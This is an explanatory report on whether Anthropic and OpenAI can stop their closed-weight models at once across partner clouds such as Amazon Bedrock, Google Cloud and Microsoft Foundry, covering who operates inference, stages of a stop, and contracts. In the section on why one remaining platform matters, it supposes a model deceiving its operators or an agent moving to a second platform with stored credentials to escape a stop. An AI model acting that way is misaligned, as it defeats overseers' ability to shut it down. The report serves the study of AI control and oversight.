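# Frontier closed-weight AI models sold through several cloud platforms, and whether the developer can stop them all at once

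## How closed-weight models are sold through several clouds

A trained AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Running the weights on suitable chips to answer users' requests is called inference or serving. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough of the right hardware can do this without the company that trained the model. Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can take the model back. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models, so these are called closed-weight models.

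A closed-weight model can have several sellers. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a first-party service, which consists of their own apps and an application programming interface (API) that customers' software uses to send requests. Both also sell through hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI through Amazon and Microsoft. A cloud company in this role, called a partner cloud, may keep a copy of the weights on its own systems. A developer withdrawing a model therefore has to reach other companies' machines, staff and customers.

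Developers sell this way in large part because it makes procurement easier for customers. A bank that has already committed to spending a certain sum with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and whose security staff have approved AWS, can add a model without taking on a new supplier. When OpenAI's models became available there in April 2026, Amazon (2026) told customers they could count their use of the models toward existing spending commitments and keep the access controls and logs they already had. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said that business customers want the models "in a trusted environment that they know", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's models are now available everywhere*. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) reported that in under six months its models had grown faster on Amazon's platform than those of any other provider. A developer that sold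 only through its own service, where it controls everything, would give up a good deal of business.

### One request, three routes

A programmer at an insurance company might want Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic offers to all users, to find a fault in billing software.

If the company is a direct customer of Anthropic, its software sends the question to Anthropic's API with the model's name and a key that Anthropic issued. Anthropic's systems check the key, apply safeguards against misuse, and pass the text to the machines that hold the model's weights and generate the answer. Anthropic then bills the company $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) and $40 per million output tokens, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic can stop serving the model to direct customers by changing only its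 own systems.

If the company buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, its programmer sends the same question to an AWS address with AWS credentials. AWS checks whether the account may use the model and returns the answer, and the customer manages no servers. The request doesn't depend on a key from Anthropic, so it would still work if Anthropic cancelled every API key it has issued. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*, AWS does not share users' inputs or the models' outputs with the model providers, and the bill for certain models comes from AWS Marketplace because outside companies sell them as "Third-Party Content". Google has a similar arrangement. Requests for a partner's model go to Google's own endpoints, the network addresses that accept requests, according to Google Cloud's *Use partner models*.

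The programmer may also type the question into GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, without dealing with a cloud or with Anthropic. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Microsoft announced it on the same day for Copilot and for Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building with AI models. In this case Copilot is a downstream service, which passes requests to a model that someone else hosts. Databricks, a data-analytics company, is another. *Claude Fable 5 is now available on Databricks*, by Bilal, Zhou and colleagues, described how Databricks customers on AWS, Azure (Microsoft's cloud) and Google Cloud get access through a gateway, software that forwards and controls requests.

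A downstream service without its own copy of the weights loses access to a model when its host stops serving it. Such a service is therefore less of a problem than a partner cloud for a developer trying to stop the model everywhere. The exception is a gateway that has accounts with two hosts. If the first host refuses a request, the gateway can send the next one to the second, and its users may see no interruption.

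### Who sells what in December 2026

Google's platform has changed its name. Vertex AI, under which most older documents describe it, gave way in April 2026 to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as Sheryl Hodge reported for the trade site Reworked. Claude Fable 5.2 became generally available there on November 9, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Microsoft (2026) announced it for Foundry on the same date, with Claude Mythos 5.2 for customers whom Anthropic has verified. (Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards.)

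AWS sells Claude through Bedrock and through a separate product named Claude Platform on AWS. It offered Fable 5 through both in June (AWS, 2026) and Fable 5.1 through both in September (AWS, 2026). Amazon's dated list of Claude releases runs up to Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7. AWS probably sells Fable 5.2 too, since it offered the two earlier Fable models, but the evidence is weaker and comes from a software directory, TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

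OpenAI's models became available through several clouds more recently. They reached Bedrock one day after Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute them ended, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. When the company launched its next flagship in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the company's own API, Azure and Bedrock as ways to get it. Microsoft's post on the GPT-6 family, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), followed on September 22. A partner cloud's range can lag behind the developer's own. The newer GPT-6.2 models came out in November in ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but Amazon's running list of OpenAI releases still ended with GPT-6 Astra late that month.

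At least one other cloud company, Oracle, is due to sell OpenAI's models. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Oracle customers would soon be able to spend their Oracle credits on the models and on Codex. Oracle described this as a purchase through its marketplace but did not say whose machines would run the models, so Oracle may sell access to them without hosting them.

| Developer | Where customers can buy | Models | Source |
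|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First-party service | Fable 5.2; Mythos 5.2 for approved organizations | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS | Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5 on both; Fable 5.2 on AWS according to a directory | AWS, Amazon, TrustList |
| Anthropic | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Fable 5.2 | Google Cloud |
| Anthropic | Microsoft Foundry | Fable 5.2; Mythos 5.2 for authorized customers | Microsoft |
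| OpenAI | First-party service | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Azure, through Microsoft Foundry | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Moneypenny |
| OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber for eligible customers; Codex | Amazon, OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Oracle's marketplace | Frontier models and Codex, announced in June 2026 | Oracle |
| Google | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen | Google Cloud |

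Google's row differs from the others because the developer and the cloud are the same company. Google trains Gemini, owns the data centers and runs the platform, so it can withdraw Gemini 4 Neon from that platform without another company's agreement. The withdrawal may still be slow, and the people responsible for sales may resist it. The same platform also carries Claude, which Anthropic would have to contact Google to withdraw.

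Models are also starting to run in more places than a table of sellers shows. On December 2, AWS began to let customers run Claude in data centers owned by the customers rather than by AWS or Anthropic, on installations that AWS sells as AI Factories, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

### Who operates the machines

Whether a developer can stop a model depends more on who operates the inference systems than on which company bills the customer. In cloud-operated hosting, the partner cloud runs the model on systems that the developer cannot access. The developer has handed over the weights, perhaps in encrypted form, and the cloud's engineers decide which machines load them and which requests those machines answer. To stop the model, the developer has to send the cloud what can be called a revocation request and wait for the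 cloud to act.

In developer-operated hosting, the developer runs the model and the cloud handles sales, login or billing. The customer has a contract and an account with the cloud, and may not be able to tell from the screen that the developer runs the model. But the developer can switch the model off without asking the cloud, just as it can in its own app.

A developer can rent machines in a cloud company's data center and keep the controls to itself, so the location of the chips does not establish who can shut a model down. The usual sales descriptions do not establish it either. When Claude in Foundry became generally available at the end of June 2026, Microsoft stressed that inference takes place in Azure and that Anthropic acts as data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) and is responsible for the service-level agreement, the promise about uptime, according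 to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*. That description covers where the model runs and who is legally responsible, but not who can shut it down.

### What stopping a model involves

"Switching off" a model can mean at least four things, which usually take effect at different times.

1. **The platform refuses new requests.** A customer who asks for the model gets an error message, or an answer from another model.
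2. **The platform ends running sessions.** Work that it accepted before the refusal began comes to a halt.
3. **The platform releases reserved capacity.** Chips that it had set aside for the model, often because a customer paid in advance, become free for other uses.
4. **The host deletes the weights.** Every copy goes, including backups, and nobody can restart the model without a new delivery from the developer.

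The difference between refusing requests and ending sessions matters more than it did when people mostly used models for short chats. Microsoft reports that in Anthropic's tests Fable 5.2 worked on engineering problems for hours and up to days while directing other AI agents. An agent of this kind normally sends a new request for each step, so a platform can stop it within minutes by refusing all requests, but not by refusing only new customers or new sessions. Jobs already in a queue can also continue after a platform starts refusing new requests, unless someone clears the queue. For example, Google Cloud sells a cheaper "deferred" service for its own Gemini models that aims to finish a job within 24 hours of accepting it.

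Reserved capacity is mainly a commercial matter, though it can delay a stop. Google Cloud sells provisioned throughput, a fixed rate of processing, and since November 10 customers have been able to see whether an order is active, expired, declined, canceled or terminated. A customer with an active order for a withdrawn model has paid for something the provider no longer delivers. The customer and the provider will have to agree on a refund or a substitute, and a provider with many such customers has a reason to ask the developer whether the stop is necessary.

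Deletion is the slowest stage and the hardest for an outsider to check. When a customer adapts a model to its own data on Bedrock, AWS trains a separate copy of the base model, so a complete deletion must also remove these private copies. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a platform could remove Fable from its catalog and still serve the same weights under the name Mythos. In most emergencies, deletion can wait as long as the earlier stages remain in effect. It becomes urgent if the developer no longer trusts the host or fears that someone will steal the copy.

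Stop time is the time from the decision to withdraw a model until the last platform refuses requests for it. If the developer decides at time t₀, and platforms 1 to n begin to refuse requests at times t₁ to tₙ, then

stop time = max(t₁, …, tₙ) − t₀.

The maximum delay across platforms matters more than the average. Suppose a developer decides at noon to stop a model and closes its own API at 12:05, then one partner cloud follows at 12:40 and another at 18:00. The average delay is a little over two hours, but the stop time is six. On a cloud-operated platform, the developer has to notify the right people, the cloud has to decide whether to comply, and its engineers have to roll out the change to every region. Where the developer operates the hosting, only the rollout remains. The measure covers only refusals, so sessions that survive the refusal, or weights on a disk, must be timed separately.

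Clouds plan the ordinary retirement of a model long in advance. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation gives June 9, 2027, a year after launch, as the earliest date for the end of service, and lists a "legacy" period of at least six months. Customers like such schedules because they leave time to test a replacement. An emergency stop removes that time, which harms customers such as a hospital whose software depends on the model. This is one reason a cloud might hesitate to carry out a stop.

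### Why one remaining platform matters

Two kinds of emergency would call for stopping a model on every platform at once. The developer may find after release that the model is dangerous in users' hands, for instance because they can reliably bypass its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Or the model may act against its operators, the people and companies that run it, by deceiving them or working around their controls. If the fault is in the weights, it is present on every platform that hosts the model.

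How much a partial stop helps depends on how the harm arises. If a model makes the same harmful mistake once in every million requests, stopping nine tenths of the traffic prevents about nine tenths of the harm, and a platform that is slow to stop is a minor problem. But a determined attacker needs only one working platform and has a strong reason to open an account there. Clouds have also made moving easy. AWS, for example, advertises a single API for all of Bedrock's models so that customers can switch with few changes to their code. An AI agent working against its operators might also move to a second platform if it has credentials for one. In these cases, a stop that reaches four out of five platforms may achieve very little.

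The developer may also be slow to learn what is happening on a partner's platform. If AWS does not pass on inputs and outputs, Anthropic cannot search them for signs of trouble as it can its own traffic. Anthropic designates its strongest models as Covered Models, which AWS says carry extra data retention, safety review and access policies wherever customers buy them. So a developer can set terms on every cloud at once, at least for how customers use a model, but asking a partner for the right to have the model removed at short notice is a bigger request.

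### Three separate questions

Whether a developer can stop all of its partners at once is three separate questions, and their answers can differ.

- **Can the developer stop a partner itself?** This is a technical matter, and the answer depends on who operates the hosting and whether the developer has kept some control over the weights, such as a key without which they will not run.
- **Can it oblige the partner to stop?** Here the answer lies in contracts and law. A clause that lets the developer withdraw a model gives it a claim against the cloud, but a claim does not turn off a server, and a court would take far longer than most emergencies allow.
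- **Have partners in fact stopped when asked?** Only actual cases can answer this. The most important is June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government directive.

Answering the third question does not answer the other two. If every cloud removes a model on the same afternoon, the developer might have switched it off everywhere, the clouds might have been bound by contract to comply, or a government order might have frightened their lawyers as much as the developer's. In the last case, their speed is little evidence of what they would do if the developer asked alone, for its own safety reasons, while customers were complaining and a rival cloud was still serving the model.

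## What the platforms' technical documents say about who can switch a model off

The companies' technical documents are fairly clear about who operates the servers on most platforms. Customers can buy Claude through five products on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Anthropic operates three of them (Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry and one of two offerings on Google Cloud) and can almost certainly stop a model there without asking anyone. AWS operates Amazon Bedrock and Google operates the other Google offering, and neither company describes a control that lets Anthropic stop a model there. OpenAI has less control, because Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure and AWS very probably operates them on Bedrock.

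The companies write these documents for customers who want to know where their data goes, what a model costs and how to connect to it. The documents rarely discuss emergency shutdowns, so much of what follows is inferred from which company runs which machines.

### Amazon Bedrock

AWS keeps each outside developer's models in a "model deployment account", formerly called an escrow account. An AWS account is a container for machines, storage and permissions, and people without permission cannot see or change its contents. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that each model provider has a dedicated account but cannot access it, and that AWS deploys the models within AWS. That text predates Fable 5, but in newer documents AWS states that it operates Bedrock's inference stack, the machines and software that run the model, and Anthropic's *Claude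 Platform on AWS* confirms this. So AWS holds a working copy of the weights. It does not publish how many copies exist or in what form it stores them.

The arrangement is meant to protect customers' data. A bank doesn't want Anthropic's staff to read its prompts, and the simplest guarantee is that they cannot enter the account where the prompts arrive. But the software that answers the prompts runs in the same account. Stopping it requires shutting down machines, unloading the weights or changing how AWS routes requests. A person with permission to do those things could usually also copy the traffic or turn on logging, so AWS can't give Anthropic ordinary administrator access without weakening its promise to the bank.

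AWS could give Anthropic a narrower control that only disables one model identifier, the name in each Bedrock request that specifies which model should answer. This control would reveal no prompts. AWS already separates control from data access for its own staff. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock follows a "zero operator access" model, apart from certain abuse checks. So Anthropic lacks a switch because of how AWS built the service, and customer privacy doesn't strictly require that design.

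AWS may have privately built a control that lets a developer switch off its own models, but its statement on June 12, 2026 suggests otherwise. AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic would have had less need to ask if it could revoke access itself, although it might still have sent a request as a formality.

Customers can switch a model off, but only for themselves. AWS's *Request access to models* explains how an administrator can write a policy that denies every Bedrock operation on a particular model, even across a whole organization. A hospital group that learned of a dangerous fault could cut off its own staff's access without waiting for AWS or Anthropic. This helps with accidents, but an attacker is unlikely to block a model on its own account.

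### Where a stop on Bedrock has to take effect

A model on Bedrock has several names and addresses. When Fable 5 launched, AWS offered three kinds of routing:

- **In-region.** The request stays in one AWS region, such as Northern Virginia or Stockholm.
- **Geographic.** AWS may send the request to any suitable region within an area such as the United States or Europe. These identifiers begin with "us" or "eu".
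- **Global.** AWS may send the request to any region in the world that has the model. This identifier begins with "global".

A customer in Tokyo could use Fable 5 only through the global identifier, so machines on another continent might answer that customer's requests. If AWS disabled the model only in Virginia, the system would presumably send those requests to another region. To stop the model completely, AWS has to disable every identifier or remove the model from every region that serves it. AWS does not say whether its engineers can do this with one central change or must repeat it in each region, which could greatly affect how long a stop takes.

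Fable 5 also had two endpoints on Bedrock, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`. Anthropic requires new customers to describe their intended use on a form before they call its models, but AWS exempts customers who use `bedrock-mantle`. If Anthropic and AWS stopped approving these forms, they would block new customers only at `bedrock-runtime` and would not affect existing customers.

Bedrock has a Reserved tier, in which customers commit to a term and receive dedicated throughput, but AWS offered Fable 5 only on the Standard tier, where customers pay per token. An emergency stop of Fable 5 would therefore not have left customers with unused Bedrock capacity reserved for it.

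Fable 5 has an AWS Marketplace product number, and the seller is an outside company, but the Marketplace subscription does little to help Anthropic control use of the model. Bedrock starts a subscription in the background the first time a customer calls a model of this type, and calls may succeed during the setup period of up to 15 minutes. If the customer later deletes the agreement, the next call creates it again. AWS warns administrators that blocking the subscription permission will not block the first call, and tells them to deny use of the model instead.

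These rules cover what customers can do with their own subscriptions. AWS doesn't explain what would happen to existing subscribers if Anthropic withdrew the product from sale. Perhaps only new customers would lose access. OpenAI couldn't withdraw its models this way, because AWS sells them on Bedrock outside Marketplace and they have no product number. AWS GovCloud, a separate set of regions for US government work, has its own process for enabling models, so it would need a separate check during a stop.

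### Claude Platform on AWS

Customers use the same AWS account for Claude Platform on AWS as for Bedrock. When the service launched in May 2026, AWS (2026) said that Anthropic operates it and that customer data leaves the AWS security boundary. The customer signs a request with AWS credentials, and an AWS gateway creates a token that identifies the account and forwards it to Anthropic. Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages, and the charge appears on the customer's AWS bill.

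Either company can therefore close this route, AWS by refusing to pass requests on and Anthropic by refusing to answer them. Anthropic also sets the usage limits, and new models normally arrive on the same day as on its own API, under the same identifiers. The list of models includes Fable 5.2, so AWS customers can buy that model through at least one of AWS's two Claude products. Anthropic uses separate capacity for this platform, so it may have to stop a model here separately from its own API, but it does not need anyone's consent to do so.

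The machines may belong to AWS. Anthropic says it uses AWS infrastructure and might also process requests elsewhere for workspaces created before September 18, 2026. Anthropic operates the service in both cases, so who owns the machines doesn't affect who can stop the model.

An agent session on this platform can run for up to six hours without user input before the customer has to authenticate again, while Anthropic's own service has no such limit. Revoking a customer's login might therefore leave an agent running for hours, unless Anthropic also refuses the agent's requests to the model.

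The larger difficulty is that customers can run work on more than one platform and switch when one fails, as Anthropic tells them. In an emergency stop, software set up this way would send requests to Bedrock from the platforms where Anthropic had just switched the model off, and those requests would succeed until AWS switched it off there too.

Anthropic also recommends Bedrock to organizations that need certain US government security approvals or want AWS to be the only company that processes their data. Some of the customers with the most sensitive work therefore use Claude on a platform where Anthropic cannot switch it off by itself.

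### Google's two versions of Claude

Google Cloud now sells "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed" versions of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. In the Anthropic-managed version, customers log in and pay through Google and use Anthropic's full platform, with inference running on Google Cloud. Anthropic can probably stop a model in this version as it can on Claude Platform on AWS, though Anthropic's description of the Google version is written for buyers and gives less detail about who controls the machines.

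The Google-managed version is closer to Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates it, sets the usage limits and governs data handling. Google employees Larbi and Nardini (2026) similarly write in *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* that the service relieves customers of managing accelerators, the chips that run the model.

Google also sets the retirement dates for Anthropic's models on its platform, and Anthropic warns that these can differ from its own. This is the clearest documented evidence about who controls a model on Google's platform. If Anthropic retires a model from its own API in March and Google has chosen May, Google's customers can presumably keep using it until May. An emergency shutdown differs from a planned retirement, but it would be odd for Google to control planned retirements and still give Anthropic an independent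 way to shut a model off in an emergency.

The web address for a request to the Google-managed version includes the model's name. Google's global endpoint sends requests to any region with free capacity, its multi-region endpoints keep them within the United States or the European Union, and its regional endpoints keep them in one region. Regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so a stop on Fable must cover the global endpoint and the two multi-region ones, which is fewer endpoints than on Bedrock.

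Provisioned throughput requires a regional endpoint, so if Anthropic's guide is up to date, no Google customer can have reserved it for Fable, and the refund problem arises only for older models. This is an inference from the endpoint rules, since Google Cloud advertises fixed-fee throughput for Claude only in general terms.

Customers can move between the two versions fairly easily. To follow Anthropic's migration instructions, they set up access, install a different software package and change the code that creates the connection. Most of their calls to the model can stay the same. If Anthropic stopped only the version it manages, a determined user could switch to the other in perhaps an afternoon.

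### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft changed its wording about Claude in June 2026, but the change is easy to overinterpret. During the preview, Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Azure handled billing and access, according to an early version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. This bothered some European customers. In April, Sondre (2026) pointed out on Microsoft's question forum that Claude on Bedrock and on Google's platform ran on the cloud provider's own infrastructure in EU regions, and asked when Foundry would do the same.

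When Claude became generally available in Microsoft Foundry, both companies described it as hosted on Azure. Microsoft (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* also said that Anthropic operates the inference. So part of the work moved to Microsoft's data centers, but Anthropic kept control of it.

The current version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, both of which Anthropic operates. Every Claude model in Foundry can run on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can also run on Azure infrastructure. The strongest models, Fable and Mythos, are still available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. These are the models most likely to need an emergency stop, and Microsoft apparently provides only the login, billing and the address that receives the requests.

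Claude models in Foundry retire on the same schedule as on Anthropic's API, whereas Google sets its own schedule. Foundry customers pay by use without advance commitment, so there is no reserved capacity to release. Even for models on Azure, Anthropic's systems receive the scores from its safety classifiers, and its staff can review content that the classifiers flag.

A Foundry customer can give a deployment any name, such as "my-claude-deployment", and requests then contain that name instead of the model's. A filter that looked only for the word "Fable" would miss those requests. Anthropic has to block the underlying model, which it should be able to do as the operator.

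Anthropic can presumably delete the weights of the Azure-hosted models from systems it operates, but Microsoft owns the disks. Neither company explains whether Microsoft's staff could recover the weights or restart the model. A developer that no longer trusted Microsoft would therefore need further protection, such as encryption with a key that Microsoft does not hold.

### OpenAI's models on Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud

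Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure. In a July report on Foundry's arrival in Europe, InfoQ (2026) explained that Microsoft treats these models as its own product, runs the inference and keeps customers' data within Azure. Microsoft's general description of the models it hosts for customers to call likewise states that Microsoft provides and manages both the infrastructure and the endpoint. Neither account mentions a control that would let OpenAI switch the models off.

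Many customers prefer this arrangement. InfoQ quoted Gregor Beuster, who wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's role as operator would "ruffle some feathers" at German companies and that these companies approve OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily. Hosting that gives the developer more control over stopping a model can therefore be harder to sell, and a developer that wanted direct control on every cloud would probably lose some regulated customers.

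The evidence about OpenAI on Bedrock is more indirect. AWS's rule about deployment accounts applies to every model provider. AWS also says that all inference for Bedrock Managed Agents, a service that combines OpenAI's models with its software for running agents, runs on Bedrock. AWS stores the OpenAI traffic that its classifiers flag for up to 30 days and doesn't pass it to OpenAI. Together, these facts make it very likely that AWS operates the models and that OpenAI would have to ask AWS to stop them.

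OpenAI may already have to reach a third hyperscaler, Google Cloud, to stop all copies of its models. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a guide to how Google checks for abuse, lists all versions of GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna among the models on its platform that need stricter monitoring. The guide doesn't state who runs them.

### Could a partner keep serving without the developer?

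If every request needed a live response from one of Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could stop the model by not responding, even on a cloud that holds the weights. Two features of Fable 5 look as if they could work this way: the requirement to retain and share data, and the safety classifiers.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required inputs and outputs to be retained for 30 days. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock customers had to choose the `provider_data_share` setting, which instructed AWS to keep their data and share it with the model's developer. This departed sharply from Bedrock's usual promise. Securosis, a security research firm, complained in *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that AWS had gone from a neutral broker to "a passthrough".

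But receiving the data gave Anthropic little power to stop the model. AWS says Bedrock blocks a request if the account's retention setting does not meet the model's requirement. AWS's own software checks the setting, and AWS describes no further check that the data has reached Anthropic. If Anthropic had refused the data, AWS could have stored or deleted it, and the model would probably have kept answering.

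AWS has since removed the link. Under a later rule covering Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, searches it for abuse, and does not share it with Anthropic. AWS staff may review flagged material. Some eligible customers are exempt from retention until December 31, 2026. Anthropic has therefore lost one way to see how people use these models on Bedrock, along with whatever small control the sharing gave it.

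Google Cloud says that customers must share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, the models' developer, and that both companies run automated tools over the logs. Anthropic can therefore look for misuse on Google's platform. But these tools examine records of requests, so if Anthropic withdrew its tools, the models would probably keep running with less supervision.

The classifiers that block requests are a better candidate, because they act while a request is under way. Fable 5 comes with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. AWS says that on Bedrock they can refuse a request before the model starts or cut off an answer partway through. If these classifiers ran on Anthropic's servers, Bedrock could not handle a request normally without Anthropic.

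The classifiers probably run inside AWS. AWS says that traffic between customers and models stays on its network, though it wrote this before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic could write an update that made the classifiers refuse every request, which would stop the model as effectively as shutting down the machines, but AWS would have to install it.

Even if the classifiers did run on Anthropic's servers, cutting them off could be dangerous. The result would depend on what the system is designed to do when a safety check fails to respond. If it "fails closed", it refuses the request, so the developer could stop the model by cutting off the classifiers. If it "fails open", it answers anyway, and Anthropic would have removed the protection against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons while leaving the model running. AWS does not say which it chose, so a developer would need to settle this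 with the cloud provider before relying on the classifiers in an emergency.

Two faults in July 2026 show that GitHub Copilot depended on an upstream provider to serve Claude Fable 5. On July 16, Copilot users had trouble with the model for about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) attributes this to a problem at an "upstream model provider" and reports that an average of 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 30.85%. GitHub posted its first public notice about three and a half hours after the errors began. On July 30 the model had problems again for about an hour, which GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) also attributes to an upstream provider. Both times, the service recovered once the provider fixed the fault.

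The two incidents confirm that a downstream service loses a model when the model's host fails. They are much weaker evidence that a partner cloud depends on Anthropic, because GitHub did not name the provider, which might have been Anthropic or a cloud with its own copy of the weights. Even at the worst moment on July 16, more than two thirds of requests succeeded, so the host may have had a partial fault, or GitHub may have been using more than one host.

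If Anthropic broke off all contact with the cloud providers, AWS would still have the weights for the model on Bedrock, and would still check customers' credentials, set their limits, bill them and store their traffic. Nothing in the public documents suggests that Fable 5.1 would stop working there immediately. It would miss later fixes and improvements, but a trained model doesn't degrade with use, and AWS could probably serve it for months. Google could probably do the same with the version it manages, though it would have to stop sending data to Anthropic. Whether either company would have the right to continue depends on its contract. Anthropic itself runs the model in Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS, so customers there would lose it as soon as Anthropic stopped running it.

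### What documentation cannot settle

A control's absence from a user guide is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. AWS and Google may have given Anthropic a private control, an emergency phone number or an agreed procedure, and they would have good security reasons not to describe it publicly. The guides also contain no measurements of how long a stop takes, and they can't show whether a cloud provider would comply with a request it disliked.

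These documents also go out of date quickly. AWS changed its rule on sharing Fable data within months. Anthropic's list of models on the Google-managed version ends with Fable 5.1, although Google Cloud already offers Fable 5.2. A developer planning for an emergency would need to test with each cloud provider that it can stop a model, preferably one that few people use.

The table shows who could carry out each stage of stopping a model. "Documented" means a company has stated it, "inferred" means it follows from who runs the service or from the service's published rules, and "unknown" means the documents are inconclusive.

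| Platform | Refuse new requests | End running sessions | Release reserved capacity | Delete the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS (documented) | AWS (inferred) | None offered for Fable 5 (documented) | AWS (inferred) |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic (inferred) | Anthropic (inferred) | Unknown | Anthropic (inferred) |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google (documented for planned retirement, inferred for emergencies) | Google (inferred) | None for Fable (inferred) | Google (inferred) |
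| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic (inferred) | Anthropic (inferred) | Unknown | Anthropic (inferred) |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic (inferred) | Anthropic (inferred) | None, as customers make no commitment (documented) | Anthropic (inferred) |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | Unknown | Microsoft (inferred) |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | AWS (inferred) | AWS (inferred) | Unknown | AWS (inferred) |
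| OpenAI's models on Google Cloud | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

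## What the contracts and company filings say

On Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude, Anthropic has no known switch of its own. It may still have a promise from the cloud to stop a model when told to. A contract can give a developer four different powers over a partner cloud:

1. to request a stop, through a channel that the cloud has agreed to watch;
2. to end the licence, which is the cloud's legal permission to run the model;
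3. to compel immediate removal, even if the cloud disagrees with the reasons;
4. to verify that the cloud has removed the model.

A developer may have one of these rights without the others. The right to end a licence on 90 days' notice does not let it stop the model the same day. A developer that can demand immediate removal but cannot inspect anything has to rely on the cloud provider's statement that the weights are gone.

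A developer can ask a cloud provider to shut down a model without having a contractual right to demand it. Anthropic asked AWS to do so in June 2026, and an AWS status update confirmed that the shutdown reached Amazon's platform (The Next Web, 2026). A contract could also set a deadline and require someone to be on call at night, but no published agreement between a developer and a hyperscaler is known to do either.

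Developers can also run some checks without the cloud provider's permission. Anthropic could open ordinary customer accounts in several AWS regions, send harmless requests to the withdrawn model and see whether Bedrock refuses them. This would reveal a region where AWS had left the model available, but not a copy of the weights on a disk. To find such a copy, Anthropic would need a right of inspection, which would conflict with AWS's promise to keep model providers out of the accounts where customers' prompts arrive. An independent auditor or a signed certificate of deletion would avoid the conflict. Both are common in other confidential business dealings, but neither company has announced such an arrangement.

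### Which agreements are public

The best public source on Anthropic's contracts is its Form S-1, the registration statement a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Companies tend to be franker in an S-1 than on their product pages because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

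*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) sorts the 33 exhibits in the original filing into groups. The exhibits include five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, along with a credit agreement, a chip lease, two office leases and a scheme for matching donations. None of the groups is for contracts under which Amazon, Google or Microsoft distributes Claude, so investors could not read those terms in the exhibits.

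US securities rules generally don't require a company to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends substantially on them. Anthropic may have judged that no single distribution contract met that test, although nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud platforms.

The commercial agreements that Anthropic did file have large gaps. Rijo found that the company had withheld chip prices, the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the units of capacity behind Amazon's. The rules allow a company to omit information that it treats as private and considers immaterial to investors. So even if Anthropic had published a distribution contract, it might have left out the emergency terms, since a company can argue that an attacker would benefit from reading them.

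The partners' filings add little. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the amended prospectus with what Anthropic's partners filed during 2026 and counted 18 relationships, only four of which are disclosed by name in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Amazon names Anthropic, while Microsoft does not and Google's parent, Alphabet, refers to "a private company".

| Agreement | What is public | What it reveals about stopping a model |
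|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's financing agreements with AWS and Google | Text filed in October 2026, with large redactions | Conditions on funding, which could matter after a long stop |
| Anthropic's purchases of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Terms described in the S-1 | When Anthropic can stop buying, not when a cloud must stop serving |
| Distribution of Claude by Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Not among the October exhibits | Unknown |
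| Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers | Published | The customer has a contract with Anthropic as well as with AWS |
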